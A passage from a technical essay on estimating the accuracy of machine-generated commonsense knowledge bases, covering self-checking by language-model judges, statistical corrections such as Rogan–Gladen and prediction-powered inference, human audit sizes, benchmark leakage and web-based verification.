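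This matters for commonsense projects when a builder trains a student on a knowledge base and asks the model that wrote it to judge the student's output. The student may have a different architecture, but it has learned from the judge's text. Li and colleagues found more bias when a larger share of the training data came from the related model, and found that the bias affected subjective questions most. True-or-false verdicts may therefore be less biased, but they would still be wrong wherever the student has learned a false claim that the judge also accepts.

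### Recognising a truth and producing one

A model can still usefully check its own output. Filtering improves accuracy whenever t is greater than f, and recognising a truth can be easier than producing it. For example, someone who cannot name the capital of Australia may recognise Canberra when they hear it.

A self-check can also catch a generator's random slips, which the model would reject if asked directly, but it will probably miss errors the model has learned. Suppose 15% of the generator's entries are random slips and 6.5% are learned errors, so 21.5% are false in total. If the self-check accepts 95% of the true entries, 10% of the slips and 90% of the learned errors, it would raise the share of true entries from 78.5% to 91%. But about 80% of the remaining false entries would be learned errors, and checking again with the same model would remove few of them.

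In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured how much self-checking helps on several kinds of task. They had each model answer a question 128 times and rate its own answers. They then removed the low-rated answers and measured how much accuracy improved. They call this improvement the generation-verification gap.

The gap was large for sudoku, where checking a solution takes much less work than finding one. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2 model at first solved 8.8% of four-by-four puzzles, and filtering its solutions raised this by 17 points. Smaller Qwen-2 models gained nothing, apparently because they could not reliably check even a simple grid.

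On factual questions, by contrast, self-checking barely helped. Song and colleagues tested Qwen-2 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on 3,610 questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries. The models answered between 14% and 41% correctly, and self-checking never added as much as one percentage point. Song and colleagues had expected this, because both answering and checking a factual question depend on whether the model has learned the fact.

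Song and colleagues' measure compares different answers to the same question, so it doesn't capture whether a model can identify which questions it answers badly. That ability could help people who build knowledge bases. If a model answered questions about cooking well and questions about sailing badly, a builder could improve a knowledge base by removing the entries about sailing, but the measure would not count that as an improvement.

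Davidson and colleagues reached a more optimistic conclusion about facts. They trained eight models on 150 invented facts, for example that a substance called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. The models consistently learned to verify a fact before they learned to answer a question about it. When training continued on unrelated facts, they lost the ability to answer before they lost the ability to verify.

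The team found a similar gap in commercial models. The next table combines the results for stock values, basketball scores and lottery numbers.

| Model | Correct when asked for the fact | t | f | t / f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 82% | 17% | 4.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 89% | 25% | 3.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36% | 78% | 44% | 1.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 45% | 82% | 36% | 2.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 30% | 71% | 46% | 1.5 |

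If these rates held for a model's own mistakes, self-checking would raise GPT-5.4's accuracy from 45% to 65% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 65% to 90%. The smaller models are weaker filters. When GPT-5.4 was allowed to reason for longer, it accepted more true statements (90%) but also slightly more false ones (39%).

But the researchers created the false statements in these tests. A model asked for a basketball score usually gives one to which it assigns a high probability, so it may be more likely to accept its own wrong answer than a randomly altered score. GPT-5.4's f for its own errors could therefore be much higher than 36%. If it were 82%, it would equal t, and self-checking would add nothing.

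This difference may explain why the two studies disagree. Davidson and colleagues suggest that Song and colleagues found no gap because the models had already seen the facts often enough both to answer and to verify. That is hard to reconcile with the fact that the best of Song and colleagues' models answered only 41% of the questions correctly. It seems more likely that the models could not reject their own wrong answers. But the two studies also used different models and scoring methods, so only a direct test could settle the question, with one model judging both its own errors and random errors about the same facts.

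Davidson and colleagues also found that a judge may accept an outdated fact. After they retrained their models with a new answer to one of the invented questions, the models gave the new answer but still accepted the old one when asked to verify it. Similarly, commercial models were less likely to reject a wrong song for a music chart position if it had held that position in a nearby week. A commonsense judge might likewise accept an entry that describes an abandoned custom as current, or one that is true only of a slightly different situation.

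Neither study tested commonsense triples, and the gap could be smaller for them. A question about a basketball score has one correct answer, but many inferences can follow from an event. The generator only has to produce one sensible inference, which can be an easy one, whereas the judge has to assess whatever it receives. Davidson and colleagues mention earlier work on other tasks in which models seemed better at producing output than at verifying it.

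One model can catch more mistakes by checking answers in several ways. Song and colleagues had models rate answers with a correct-or-incorrect label, a written explanation and verdict, and an explanation and score. For the largest Qwen-2 model, each method alone improved accuracy by 2.1 to 2.5 points, while keeping only the answers that passed all three improved it by 3.7 points. The methods therefore caught partly different mistakes, even though they all relied on the same learned knowledge.

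### The driver and the fuel gauge

Philosophers have discussed a similar problem with a fuel gauge. In an example by Jonathan Vogel, also discussed in Titelbaum's *Tell Me You Love Me*, a driver called Roxanne has never checked whether her gauge works. When it reads "full", she believes that the tank is full. She then compares the reading with this belief and infers that the gauge was right. After many such readings, she concludes that it is reliable.

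The gauge is reliable, but her procedure gives her no good reason to think so, because a broken gauge would have produced the same perfect record. Titelbaum calls this kind of test a "no-lose" investigation, since it can support a conclusion but can never count against it.

A judge that evaluated entries it had already accepted would accept 100% of them, whether 92% or 83% were true. The knowledge base might still be excellent, but the accept rate is not evidence of that.

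The comparison with Roxanne is weaker when a judge evaluates unfiltered entries for the first time. Roxanne takes her belief directly from the reading she compares it with, so the two always match. The judge can reject entries, even if the same model wrote them, and a very low accept rate would be a reason to investigate. Judging is also a different task from generating, so the model may catch random slips.

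Roxanne also has no other source of information about her fuel, a point the philosopher Barnett stresses. He argues that it is illegitimate to rely on a questionable source for anything, including its own reliability. If he is right, choosing a judge unrelated to the generator does not remove the problem. An untested judge is a questionable source even if it shares no errors with the generator, because nobody knows how often it is wrong.

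Roxanne cannot see into the tank, but a builder can have people check a sample of everyday statements themselves and find out how often the judge is right. A second judge that learned from much the same text is less useful, like a second dial connected to the same float in the tank. The second dial might reveal a fault in the first, but if the float is stuck, both will show the same wrong level.

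## Correcting a judge's figure with human labels

If people check a small sample of the entries that a judge has rated, a builder can measure how lenient the judge is and adjust its accept rate. The simplest adjustment starts from the formula in the last section, which gives the accept rate q in terms of the share of good entries π and the judge's true-pass and false-pass rates, t and f. Solving it for π gives:

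π = (q − f) / (t − f)

Suppose a judge accepts 89.6% of a knowledge base, and the human labels show that it passes 95% of good entries and 70% of bad ones. Then:

π = (0.896 − 0.70) / (0.95 − 0.70) = 78.4%

The judge's figure was more than eleven points too high.

This formula is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in 1978 to correct the results of imperfect medical tests. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. The correction lowers this to 2.4%, but with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate itself. Most of that uncertainty comes from the test's false-positive rate, because it was measured on only 32 people without HIV.

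A similar problem arises when a judge's t and f are close together. In the first example t − f is only 0.25. Dividing by it multiplies any error in q by four, so an accept rate one point too high makes π four points too high. Errors in t matter nearly as much. If the judge actually passes 93% of good entries instead of 95%, the estimate rises from 78% to 85%. When t equals f, the judge accepts the same share of entries whether the knowledge base is good or bad, and the formula divides by zero.

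The formula can also give impossible answers. If a judge with a t of 95% and an f of 30% accepts 96% of a knowledge base, the formula gives 102% as the share of good entries. Sampling error can cause this, and so can values of t and f that don't apply to the collection. The correction requires both rates, so it can't be made with Baser and colleagues' figures for GPT-4o, which leave f unknown.

### Prediction-powered inference

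Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a method that doesn't need t and f separately. Count each acceptance as 1 and each rejection as 0. The estimate is then:

judge's average on many entries + average of (human − judge) on the labelled entries

Suppose a judge accepts 80% of 10,000 random entries, and people label another 200 that the judge has also rated. The people accept 157 of the 200. The judge accepts 13 entries that the people reject and rejects 8 that they accept, so the people's acceptance rate minus the judge's is (8 − 13)/200, or −2.5 points. The corrected estimate of the acceptance rate is 80 − 2.5 = 77.5%.

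The human labels alone would give 157/200 = 78.5%. The combined estimate is one percentage point lower because the judge accepted 81% of the labelled entries but only 80% of the larger sample, which suggests the labelled entries were slightly better than average.

The margin of error has one part for each sample. The human and the judge disagreed on 21 of the 200 entries, so the variance of the differences is 21/200 − 0.025² = 0.104, and the margin is:

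1.96 × √(0.104/200 + 0.8 × 0.2/10,000) = 4.5 points

The interval therefore runs from 73.0% to 82.0%. With the human labels alone, the margin would be 5.7 points. The method is valid even if the judge is poor, as long as both sets of entries are random samples from the same collection and the judge did not learn from the labels. Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that survey statisticians already knew this calculation as the "difference estimator".

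A poor judge can make the confidence interval wider than the one from human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by giving the judge a weight that depends on how well its verdicts predict the labels. If the verdicts don't predict the labels at all, the weight falls to zero and the estimate is just the average of the human labels.

The next table compares the methods for a very large knowledge base in which 78.5% of the entries are good. The judge has rated every entry and passes 95% of the good ones. People have labelled a random sample of 200 entries, and their labels alone would give a margin of error of 5.7 percentage points.

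| Judge's false-pass rate (f) | Rogan–Gladen | Prediction-powered | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | ±3.9 | ±3.4 | ±3.2 |
| 30% | ±6.1 | ±4.5 | ±4.2 |
| 70% | ±15.9 | ±5.8 | ±5.4 |

With the most lenient judge, the Rogan–Gladen margin is almost three times as wide as the margin from ignoring the judge and using the human labels alone. The Rogan–Gladen formula uses the labels only to estimate t and f, and ignores their direct evidence about the share of good entries. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that the prediction-powered estimate has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen estimate in large samples.

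### When the judge has accepted every entry

All these corrections rely on the judge treating some entries differently from others. After a judge has filtered a knowledge base, its average is 100% on the labelled entries and on all the rest. If people accept 184 of 200 labelled entries, the average difference is (184 − 200)/200 = −8 points, and the prediction-powered estimate is:

100% − 8% = 92%

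This is just the human accept rate, 184/200, with the same margin of error as the human labels alone. The Rogan–Gladen formula gives no answer because t and f are both 100% among the remaining entries.

Even if the judge filtered well, its verdicts don't help measure the errors it let through. This is also true when the human labels were collected before the filtering. In the earlier example, the judge accepted 162 of the 200 labelled entries, and people accepted 149 of those 162. The estimate for the filtered collection is therefore 149/162, or 92%, but this is again a human accept rate, calculated on the labelled entries the judge kept.

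Saved scores can be more useful than yes-or-no verdicts alone. The ATOMIC-10x critic gives different scores to the triples above its cutoff, and if people reject the low-scoring ones more often, those scores can still narrow the interval around the estimated error rate. A different judge could also help, to the extent that it rejects the same entries people do. If neither the scores nor another judge's verdicts vary with human judgments, only people or another source of evidence can measure the remaining error.

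### How many entries people need to check

If 1% of a knowledge base were bad, a random sample of 300 entries would contain no bad ones with probability:

0.99³⁰⁰ = 4.9%

A builder who finds no errors in 300 random entries can claim, at the usual 95% confidence level, that the error rate is below about 1%. The upper limit for an error-free sample of n entries is roughly 3/n, so claiming a rate below 0.1% requires about 3,000 entries with no errors. One error among 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%, and three raise it to 2.6%. The size of the knowledge base hardly affects these limits, provided the sample is random.

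At the rates West and colleagues paid, three ratings for each of 300 triples would cost about $31. Cost is therefore a weak reason to skip a human audit of everyday statements, though specialists who have to look things up would charge far more.

*Credible Intervals for Knowledge Graph Accuracy Estimation* (Marchesin and Silvello, 2025) describes how to avoid paying for more labels than necessary. The auditor chooses the largest acceptable margin of error, has people label a small random batch, and calculates the accuracy and its margin. The auditor then adds batches and recalculates until the margin is small enough.

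This procedure needs a reliable formula for the margin of error. The usual formula, the Wald interval, gives 1.96 × √(1 × 0/300) = 0 when all 300 entries are correct. An auditor who trusted it could stop after one small batch with no errors and report 100% accuracy with no uncertainty. Marchesin and Silvello had already addressed the weaknesses of Wald intervals in *Efficient and Reliable Estimation of Knowledge Graph Accuracy*.

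Their newer paper replaces them with Bayesian credible intervals. The auditor starts by assigning a probability to each possible accuracy, then updates these probabilities as the labels arrive. If every accuracy from 0 to 100% is equally likely at the start, 300 correct entries out of 300 give a 95% interval from 99.0% to 100%, which agrees with the calculation above. The algorithm computes intervals from several starting assumptions at once and stops as soon as one is narrow enough. It cut labelling costs by up to 47% when the auditor wanted high precision.

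Auditors can also save effort by labelling several triples about the same entity, because someone who has looked up a person's birthplace can quickly check their profession too. This would help less with commonsense triples, because raters don't look anything up and triples that share an event tend to be good or bad together. If the correlation between them were 0.3, then 300 triples drawn as five from each of 60 events would give only as much information as about 136 independent ones.

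### Why a judge saves at most half the labels

The PPI++ column shows that a judge can stretch a fixed number of human labels. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, calculated how far this can go. If the judge rates an unlimited number of entries, n human labels can do the work of at most:

n / (1 − ρ²)

Here ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels. Their main theorem is that ρ² cannot exceed one half if the judge's agreement with the labels is at least 50% but no higher than the evaluated model's score. In that case, an estimate from 100 human labels plus the judge is at most as precise as one from 200 human labels alone, so the judge saves at most half the labels.

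For a knowledge base, the score is the share of good entries, and the condition means that the judge makes at least as many mistakes as there are bad entries. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 entries are bad, and the judge has a t of 95% and an f of 30%. It wrongly rejects about 48 good entries and wrongly accepts 15 bad ones, a total of 63 mistakes. Most of its rejections are therefore wrong, and ρ² is only 0.27. Combining 100 human labels with the judge's verdicts gives an estimate as precise as 136 labels would give alone.

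The same judge was more useful on the knowledge base with 78.5% good entries, where combining it with 100 labels gave an estimate as precise as about 187 labels alone would. A judge thus tends to help less as the collection improves. Raters accepted 96.4% of the triples in the strictest version of ATOMIC-10x, so a judge would have to disagree with the panel on fewer than 3.6% of them to avoid the limit. Few judges could probably do this, given how often the raters disagreed with each other.

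High agreement also does not guarantee that a judge will reduce the number of human labels needed. A judge that accepts every triple in that version agrees with the panel 96.4% of the time but saves no labels.

The theorem assumes yes-or-no verdicts, labels on a uniformly random sample, and an unbiased estimate (one that is right on average). Relaxing these conditions helps somewhat. In experiments by Dorner and colleagues, using the judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts reduced the number of labels needed, but by less than a factor of two when the judge was weaker than the model it rated. They also show that a judge that makes half as many mistakes as there are bad entries could reduce the number of labels needed by up to a factor of four. Such a judge may be realistic when checking is much easier than generating, or when there is plenty of data to train a specialised critic. On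 a multiple-choice benchmark with yes-or-no verdicts, the reduction exceeded a factor of two only when strong models judged the much weaker Llama-2-7B.

Even saving nearly half the human labels may not cover the cost of the judge. With 200 labels and an f of 30%, PPI++ reduces the margin from 5.7 to 4.2 points. Paying people to label about 170 more triples would achieve the same reduction for about $18 at West and colleagues' rates. At BLADE's prices, 10,000 verdicts from one judge would cost about $60 to $190, although judging short triples without evidence would be cheaper. The judge is worthwhile if the builder already has its verdicts or if human labels are expensive.

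### Using judges to choose the sample

A more recent paper, *LLMs as Stratification Signals for KG Accuracy Evaluation* (Marchesin, Ceccarello and Silvello, 2026), found that accuracy figures taken directly from language models could be off by as much as 45%. It therefore uses the models only to group entries, and relies on human labels for the accuracy figure.

Several models first rate each triple from memory. The program averages their votes for each entity and groups entities with similar averages. People then label a random sample from each group, and the final figure weights each group's result by the group's size.

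For example, suppose the models all approve of 80% of a knowledge base and disagree about the other 20%. People would accept 98% of the entries in the first group and 60% in the second. For the same margin of error, sampling both groups in proportion to their size would require 27% fewer labels than sampling without groups. Dividing the labels equally between the groups would require about half as many as sampling without groups, because more of the labels would go to the group where people's verdicts are less certain. If the models' votes were unrelated to people's judgments, the equal division would require about 36% more labels than sampling without groups, but the estimate would still be unbiased.

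On real knowledge graphs, Marchesin and colleagues cut labelling costs by 11% to 54% compared with earlier sampling methods. This is consistent with the limit described by Dorner and colleagues, which applies to uniform sampling. To reduce the cost of running the models, Marchesin's team had them rate only 0.25% of the triples in very large graphs and trained smaller models to imitate the ratings.

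### Reusing the correction for another knowledge base

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, argue for the Rogan–Gladen formula because its correction can be reused. A builder who has measured a judge once can apply the same correction to the next knowledge base without collecting new labels, provided t and f stay the same.

A judge that accepts 95% of good entries (t) and 30% of bad ones (f) overstates accuracy by 2.5 points on a collection with 78.5% good entries. On a collection with 95% good entries, the same judge accepts 91.8%. The Rogan–Gladen formula correctly adjusts this to 95%. Reusing the prediction-powered correction of −2.5 points from the first collection would give 89%, because the average difference between human and judge labels changes with the share of good entries.

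But f can also change, particularly if the new generator makes mistakes that the judge shares. Suppose f rises from 30% to 70% and the judge accepts 89.6% of the new collection, as in the first example. The old value of f gives:

π = (0.896 − 0.30) / (0.95 − 0.30) = 92%

The real figure is 78%, so the correction has moved the estimate further from the truth than the raw accept rate was.

In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found a similar failure with real models. He compared how well Google's Gemma 3 12B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B answered biology questions, with Mistral Large as the judge. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but the judge's raw figures put it 12.7 points behind. The Rogan–Gladen correction, using the same error rates for both models, put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49 points. The judge's t − f was 0.38 for Qwen's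 answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's.

Fresh labels for each model removed the confident wrong answer, but the Rogan–Gladen interval became too wide to be useful. PPI++ identified the better model but overestimated its lead at 15 points, with an interval that excluded the true lead of 4.8. Fiedler recommends weakening the claim when t − f is low, rather than looking for the correction that gives the most favourable result.

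The judge's error rates can also vary within a collection. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes a method that includes the judge's error rates in the estimation and can let them differ between groups of outputs. For a commonsense knowledge base, the groups might be relations, since a judge could be strict about what X needed beforehand and lenient about how X feels.

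Lee and colleagues recommend publishing a corrected figure with an interval that covers the uncertainty in both the judge's sample and the human labels. Fiedler adds that authors should state whether they corrected the figure, how they chose the labelled entries, and what t and f were, with an interval for each. Comparisons between two knowledge bases need separate error rates for each. Much of this fits in a table that counts the labelled entries accepted by both the people and the judge, by only the people, by only the judge, and by neither. Readers could work out every correction described here from these counts and the judge's overall accept rate.

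### Errors in the human labels

Lee and colleagues explicitly treat human evaluation as the ground truth and assume that any disagreement has already been resolved. The other corrections also have to treat a set of labels as correct. They estimate the share of the knowledge base that the same kind of raters would accept if they rated all of it. If both the raters and the judge accept a false statement, their labels don't differ, so no correction removes the error.

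Random mistakes by human raters can also make many of their "bad" labels wrong when most entries are good. Suppose 950 of 1,000 entries are good, and a panel misclassifies 3% of the good entries and 3% of the bad ones, about the rate that disagreement among ATOMIC-10x's raters might imply. The panel then rejects about 29 good entries and 48 or 49 of the 50 bad ones, so more than a third of the entries it labels "bad" are good.

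If the judge's real t is 95% and its real f is 10%, it will accept about 27 of those 29 good entries and 5 of the bad ones. Measured against the panel's labels, it appears to accept 32 of 77 bad entries, which gives an f of 41% instead of 10%. The Rogan–Gladen formula then returns 92.3%, the panel's accept rate, instead of the true share of good entries, 95%. More labels of the same quality would narrow the interval around 92.3% without correcting the error.

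The 300-entry audit is especially sensitive to such mistakes. A panel that wrongly rejects 3% of good entries would accept all 300 entries in a flawless sample only about once in 9,000 audits. Supporting a claim that the error rate is below 1% therefore requires more careful raters than those who spent six seconds on each triple, or a second check of every rejected entry. Some accepted entries also need a second check to catch bad ones the panel missed.

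Specialists could supply those second labels, and the panel would then be the cheap rater whose votes are corrected. Dorner and colleagues note that their limit applies to crowd workers as well as to models. If a panel makes at least as many mistakes as there are bad entries, its votes can reduce the number of specialist labels needed by at most half.

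## Checks against evidence from outside the models

The critic, the judge and the human panel can all accept a false statement if they make the same mistake. To catch it, a builder needs a test that doesn't depend on their judgments. A builder can test whether the knowledge base helps a model answer questions that people wrote. A builder can also search for each entry on the web, or compare entries with records of what people and objects do.

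### Answering human-written questions

Liu and colleagues tested whether Vera, their broadly trained critic, makes generated knowledge more useful. For each commonsense question, a language model wrote several statements that might help, and Vera discarded those it scored 0.5 or less. UnifiedQA, a separate question-answering model, then answered the question using the remaining statements.

| Statements given to UnifiedQA | Correct answers |
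|---|---|
| None | 60.5% |
| From GPT-3 | 67.4% |
| From GPT-3, filtered by Vera | 70.7% |
| From Rainier | 61.8% |
| From Rainier, filtered by Vera | 64.9% |

Filtering with Vera added about three points for each generator and helped on every benchmark. The answer keys came from the benchmarks, so a mistake that Vera shared with GPT-3 would have lowered the score instead of raising it.

However, Vera was trained on 19 labelled commonsense datasets, mostly sets of questions, and it answers over 80% of benchmark questions correctly by itself. If it discards "Spoons cut paper" and keeps "Scissors cut paper", it has practically chosen the answer for UnifiedQA. A good filter should do this, but if the test included benchmarks that Vera was trained on, some of the gain may come from its familiarity with their questions.

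This experiment used statements written for each question. To test a whole knowledge base, *CAR* uses an earlier method that turns every triple into a multiple-choice question. A triple about X arriving at a bar becomes "What does X want to do?", with "relax" as the correct answer. The wrong answers come from triples about events that share no keywords with this one.

The model hides one word at a time and predicts it from the rest. For a text of n words, the score is:

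S = −(1/n) × sum of log P(word | all the other words)

A low score means the words fit together well, so the model chooses the answer with the lowest score. After training on the converted triples, it is tested on five commonsense benchmarks whose questions it has not trained on. The table shows its average accuracy. The last column is from *CANDLE*, which applied Vera's training method to a version of T5.

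| Training data | RoBERTa | DeBERTa | T5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No knowledge base | 56.6% | 45.6% | |
| ATOMIC (human-written) | 65.9% | 71.8% | 66.9% |
| ATOMIC-10x | 63.8% | 71.4% | 66.1% |

The five benchmarks have 7,812 questions in total, so the difference between two averages has a margin of error of about 1.4 points. Human-written ATOMIC is therefore clearly ahead only with RoBERTa. The T5 comparison is also hard to interpret, because *CANDLE*'s description suggests that its "ATOMIC-10x" data may be ATOMIC plus a sample of machine-written triples.

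One of the benchmarks, Social IQA, favours the human-written data because its situations come from ATOMIC and its questions follow ATOMIC's nine relations. Without Social IQA, ATOMIC's lead with RoBERTa shrinks from 2.1 points to 1.4, and with DeBERTa the two knowledge bases are level at about 74.3%.

The results also depend on which model is trained. On CommonsenseQA, RoBERTa scores 4.8 points higher when trained on ATOMIC than on ATOMIC-10x, but DeBERTa scores 4.6 points lower. A difference in how many of the entries are true could not explain both results.

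*CANDLE* also tested models on writing inferences, and here ATOMIC-10x did better than ATOMIC. GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 were each trained on one of the two knowledge bases and then on ATOMIC-2020, and four experts rated 200 inferences from each version. The experts' acceptance rate was 7 to 8 percentage points higher for the versions that started with ATOMIC-10x. Each gap is within its margin of error of about nine points, but the two together suggest a real advantage. *CANDLE* suggests that ATOMIC-10x did better because its relations match those of ATOMIC-2020 more closely. This test again relies on human votes, so it cannot expose a mistake that the experts share.

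### Why a gain does not certify single entries

Before training, DeBERTa scored barely above the 40.7% that random guessing would get on the five benchmarks. Training raised its score to over 70%, though probably not only by teaching it new facts about everyday life. DeBERTa also learned how to choose between answers, which it could have learned from triples that were partly wrong.

*CAR* tested different critic cutoffs and found that filtering ATOMIC-10x at 0.9 barely changed average benchmark scores. The averages were 71.4% with DeBERTa and 63.3% with RoBERTa without a filter, and 71.2% and 63.1% with it. Since the critic can raise the human accept rate by 18 points, these averages are a poor measure of how many entries are false.

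*CAR* suggests that ATOMIC-10x did no better because the training questions count some reasonable answers as wrong. For example, a question about what people do after a football game might count "have a drink" as wrong. Three experts found such mistakes in 42.7% of the questions when ATOMIC-10x triples were added to ATOMIC, and in 45.7% of the questions from ATOMIC alone. Since the mistakes were no more common with ATOMIC-10x, they do not explain the result.

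The benchmarks also cover only a tiny part of the knowledge base. Even if every question depended on a different triple, 7,812 questions would test about 0.1% of ATOMIC-10x's 6.46 million entries. Adding or deleting one false triple would probably not change the score.

Leakage weakens the evidence further, because benchmark questions circulate online and a generator may have seen them in training. If the generator writes the answers into a knowledge base, a student model can score well on those questions even if the other entries are poor. Leakage can also hide a real benefit of the knowledge base, because a model that has already memorised the answers gains nothing from reading them again.

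*CANDLE* acknowledges that Llama 2, which generated its concrete events, had been trained on some of the evaluation benchmarks. To see whether this mattered, the team compared the generated knowledge with the evaluation data. For question answering, 5.3% of the data had a similarity score above 0.5, a share the team considers minimal.

But *CANDLE*'s gain was also small. With T5, its knowledge base beat the best alternative by 1.4 points, 69.4% to 68.0%. If 5.3% of the test questions had leaked and the model would otherwise have missed 32% of them, answering all the leaked questions correctly would add 1.7 points, enough to account for the whole gain. Probably not every similar entry gave away an answer, but the check does not rule out leakage as the cause.

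Even without leakage, the answer keys reflect what their writers believed. Crowd workers wrote the correct answers for Social IQA, for instance, so a model could score points for choosing a popular misconception.

### Searching the web for support

In *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization*, Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) used web pages to check individual entries in GPTKB, a collection of 101 million triples from OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. To build it, they asked the model for facts about the engineer Vannevar Bush, then about each person, place or thing in its answers, and so on.

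Each triple was checked against text excerpts from the top five results of a search for its subject and object. Llama-3.1-70B decided whether the excerpts supported the triple. It was told to compare the texts rather than rely on its own knowledge, but models do not always follow such instructions.

The team repeated the exercise with stronger generators. *GPTKB v1.5* (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4.1, and *GPTKB 2.0* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) used GPT-5.1. Each model-checked sample had 1,000 triples, and the human-checked sample had 200.

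| Collection and checker | True | Plausible | Implausible | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTKB, model | 31% | 61% | 1% | 7% |
| GPTKB v1.5, model | 75.5% | 5.0% | | 19.5% |
| GPTKB 2.0, model | 92.8% | 5.5% | 1.2% | 0.5% |
| GPTKB 2.0, person | 94.5% | 2.5% | 1.0% | 2.0% |

The accuracy figure for the first row depends heavily on which triples are counted. It is 31% if only true triples count as correct, 82% (31/38) if only true and false triples are considered, and 92% if plausible triples also count as correct. So many triples may have been rated only plausible partly because the search left out the relation, so it could return pages that mention both Vannevar Bush and MIT without explaining how they are connected.

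The share of false triples rose from 7% to 19.5% with GPT-4.1, although it is a stronger model. The most likely explanation is that the checker used a different boundary between "plausible" and "false". In a manual check of 100 triples from v1.5, 75% were correct, 14% were incorrect, and the rest were left undecided, mostly because parts of them made no sense.

Comparisons that use the same procedure are more reliable. In the 2024 paper, Hu and colleagues ran the web check on about 20,000 subjects from each of three generators. They found support for 38% of the triples from GPT-4o mini, 69% from Llama-3.1-70B and 78% from GPT-4o. The results of this check clearly vary with the quality of the entries, unlike the benchmark averages in *CAR*.

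The result also depends on what the checker sees. GPTKB 2.0 gives each subject a short description, which can distinguish Munich the city from *Munich* the film. When Hu and colleagues hid these descriptions from the model, the share of statements it marked true fell from 92.8% to 80.0%. Some of the drop must come from confusing subjects with the same name, so the higher figure is probably fairer. But the descriptions are part of the generated knowledge base, so a check that uses them does not rest entirely on outside evidence.

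Missing evidence is common even for well-known subjects. For *LLMpedia* (2026), Saeed and Razniewski had language models write encyclopedia articles from memory. On subjects that Wikipedia covers, 68.4% of the claims were true, 1.2% false and 30.5% unverifiable. On subjects that Wikipedia doesn't cover, 57.6% were true where usable web evidence existed.

A supported triple agrees with a web page, which is good evidence for a fact like a birthplace if the page is reliable. But the generator may have learned the fact from that same page. If so, the check shows that the model reproduced the page correctly but would miss any error on the page.

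### What people seldom write down

The same method would work less well for commonsense because of the reporting bias that Gordon and Van Durme measured. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) describes how this bias makes text overrepresent unlikely events and underrepresent likely ones.

A web check could therefore accept unlikely entries and reject likely ones. It would find plenty of support for "X boards a plane / as a result / X's plane crashes", and perhaps none for "X gets off the plane at the other end". Counting unsupported entries as failures would remove some of the entries most likely to be true, while counting them as plausible would let nearly everything pass.

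*The World of an Octopus* (2021) found that text mentions an object's colour less often if the object has only one typical colour. It criticises an earlier study for taking the correct colours from Wikipedia, since this builds the same bias into the answer key.

Romero and Razniewski (2022), in *Do Children Texts Hold The Key To Commonsense Knowledge?*, found that children's texts contain many more commonsense statements, and more typical ones, than other texts. Children's texts are written for readers who know less, so they state obvious facts more often. Someone building a knowledge base could search them for support for generated statements, but would need to be careful with fiction, such as stories about talking animals.

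Questions are another source of evidence, because a person who asks why bananas turn brown reveals that they do. *Commonsense Properties from Query Logs and Question Answering Forums* (2019) describes Quasimodo, a system that collects everyday properties from questions and removes bad ones by combining signals from several other sources. This approach suits a builder of commonsense triples better than a search for direct statements. But people also ask about oddities, so the questions have a strong reporting bias.

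### When models write the web pages

Web pages become weaker evidence as models write more of them. *LLMPEDIA* (2026) presents about 1.3 million model-written encyclopedia articles and mentions another generated encyclopedia, xAI's Grokipedia, which does not disclose its methods. GPTKB also has a public website with a page for each subject, so a web search to verify one of its triples could return GPTKB's own page.

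Suppose 80% of a knowledge base is true, and a web check finds support for 90% of the true entries and 5% of the false ones. The check then finds support for 73% of all entries (0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.05). If text generated by models later repeats some of the false claims online, and the check finds support for 30% of the false entries as a result, the overall figure rises to 78% even though the knowledge base has not improved.

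A builder can avoid most of this by accepting only pages from before about 2022, or only sources with known human editors. Old pages cannot confirm recent facts, but this matters less for commonsense because everyday life changes slowly. The generator probably trained on many of those pages, though, so they are not fully independent evidence.

### Records of people and things

Psychologists collect feature norms by asking people to list the properties of things such as dogs or hammers, and typicality norms by asking how well an example fits a category. Unlike a panel's raters, the participants do not see the generated entry. A knowledge base would do well against feature norms if it contained the features that people list most often. But these norms omit some true features, since few people would think to list that a dog has a spleen.

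Surveys can test claims about behaviour. In time-use surveys, people record what they did during a day, which could show what usually happens before or after an event. Other surveys ask people how they feel during an activity. For physical claims, researchers can measure objects or use a simulation that calculates how they move. Whether a claim passes would depend on physics and on the weights and materials chosen for the objects, not on how often people write about the subject.

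No one appears to have tested ATOMIC-10x, I2D2's statements, NovaCOMET or CANDLE's knowledge base in any of these ways. The closest published work tests language models rather than the collections they generate. *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (2022) compared the colours that models assigned to objects with CoDa, a dataset of human judgements about colour, and with colours mentioned in Wikipedia. All the models, including those also trained on images, matched Wikipedia more closely than CoDa. Larger models did no better, though all the models were small by current standards.

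That result is a reason to run the same comparison on a generated knowledge base. The entries may reproduce the slant of the generator's training text, and a web search or a judge trained on similar text would probably not detect it.

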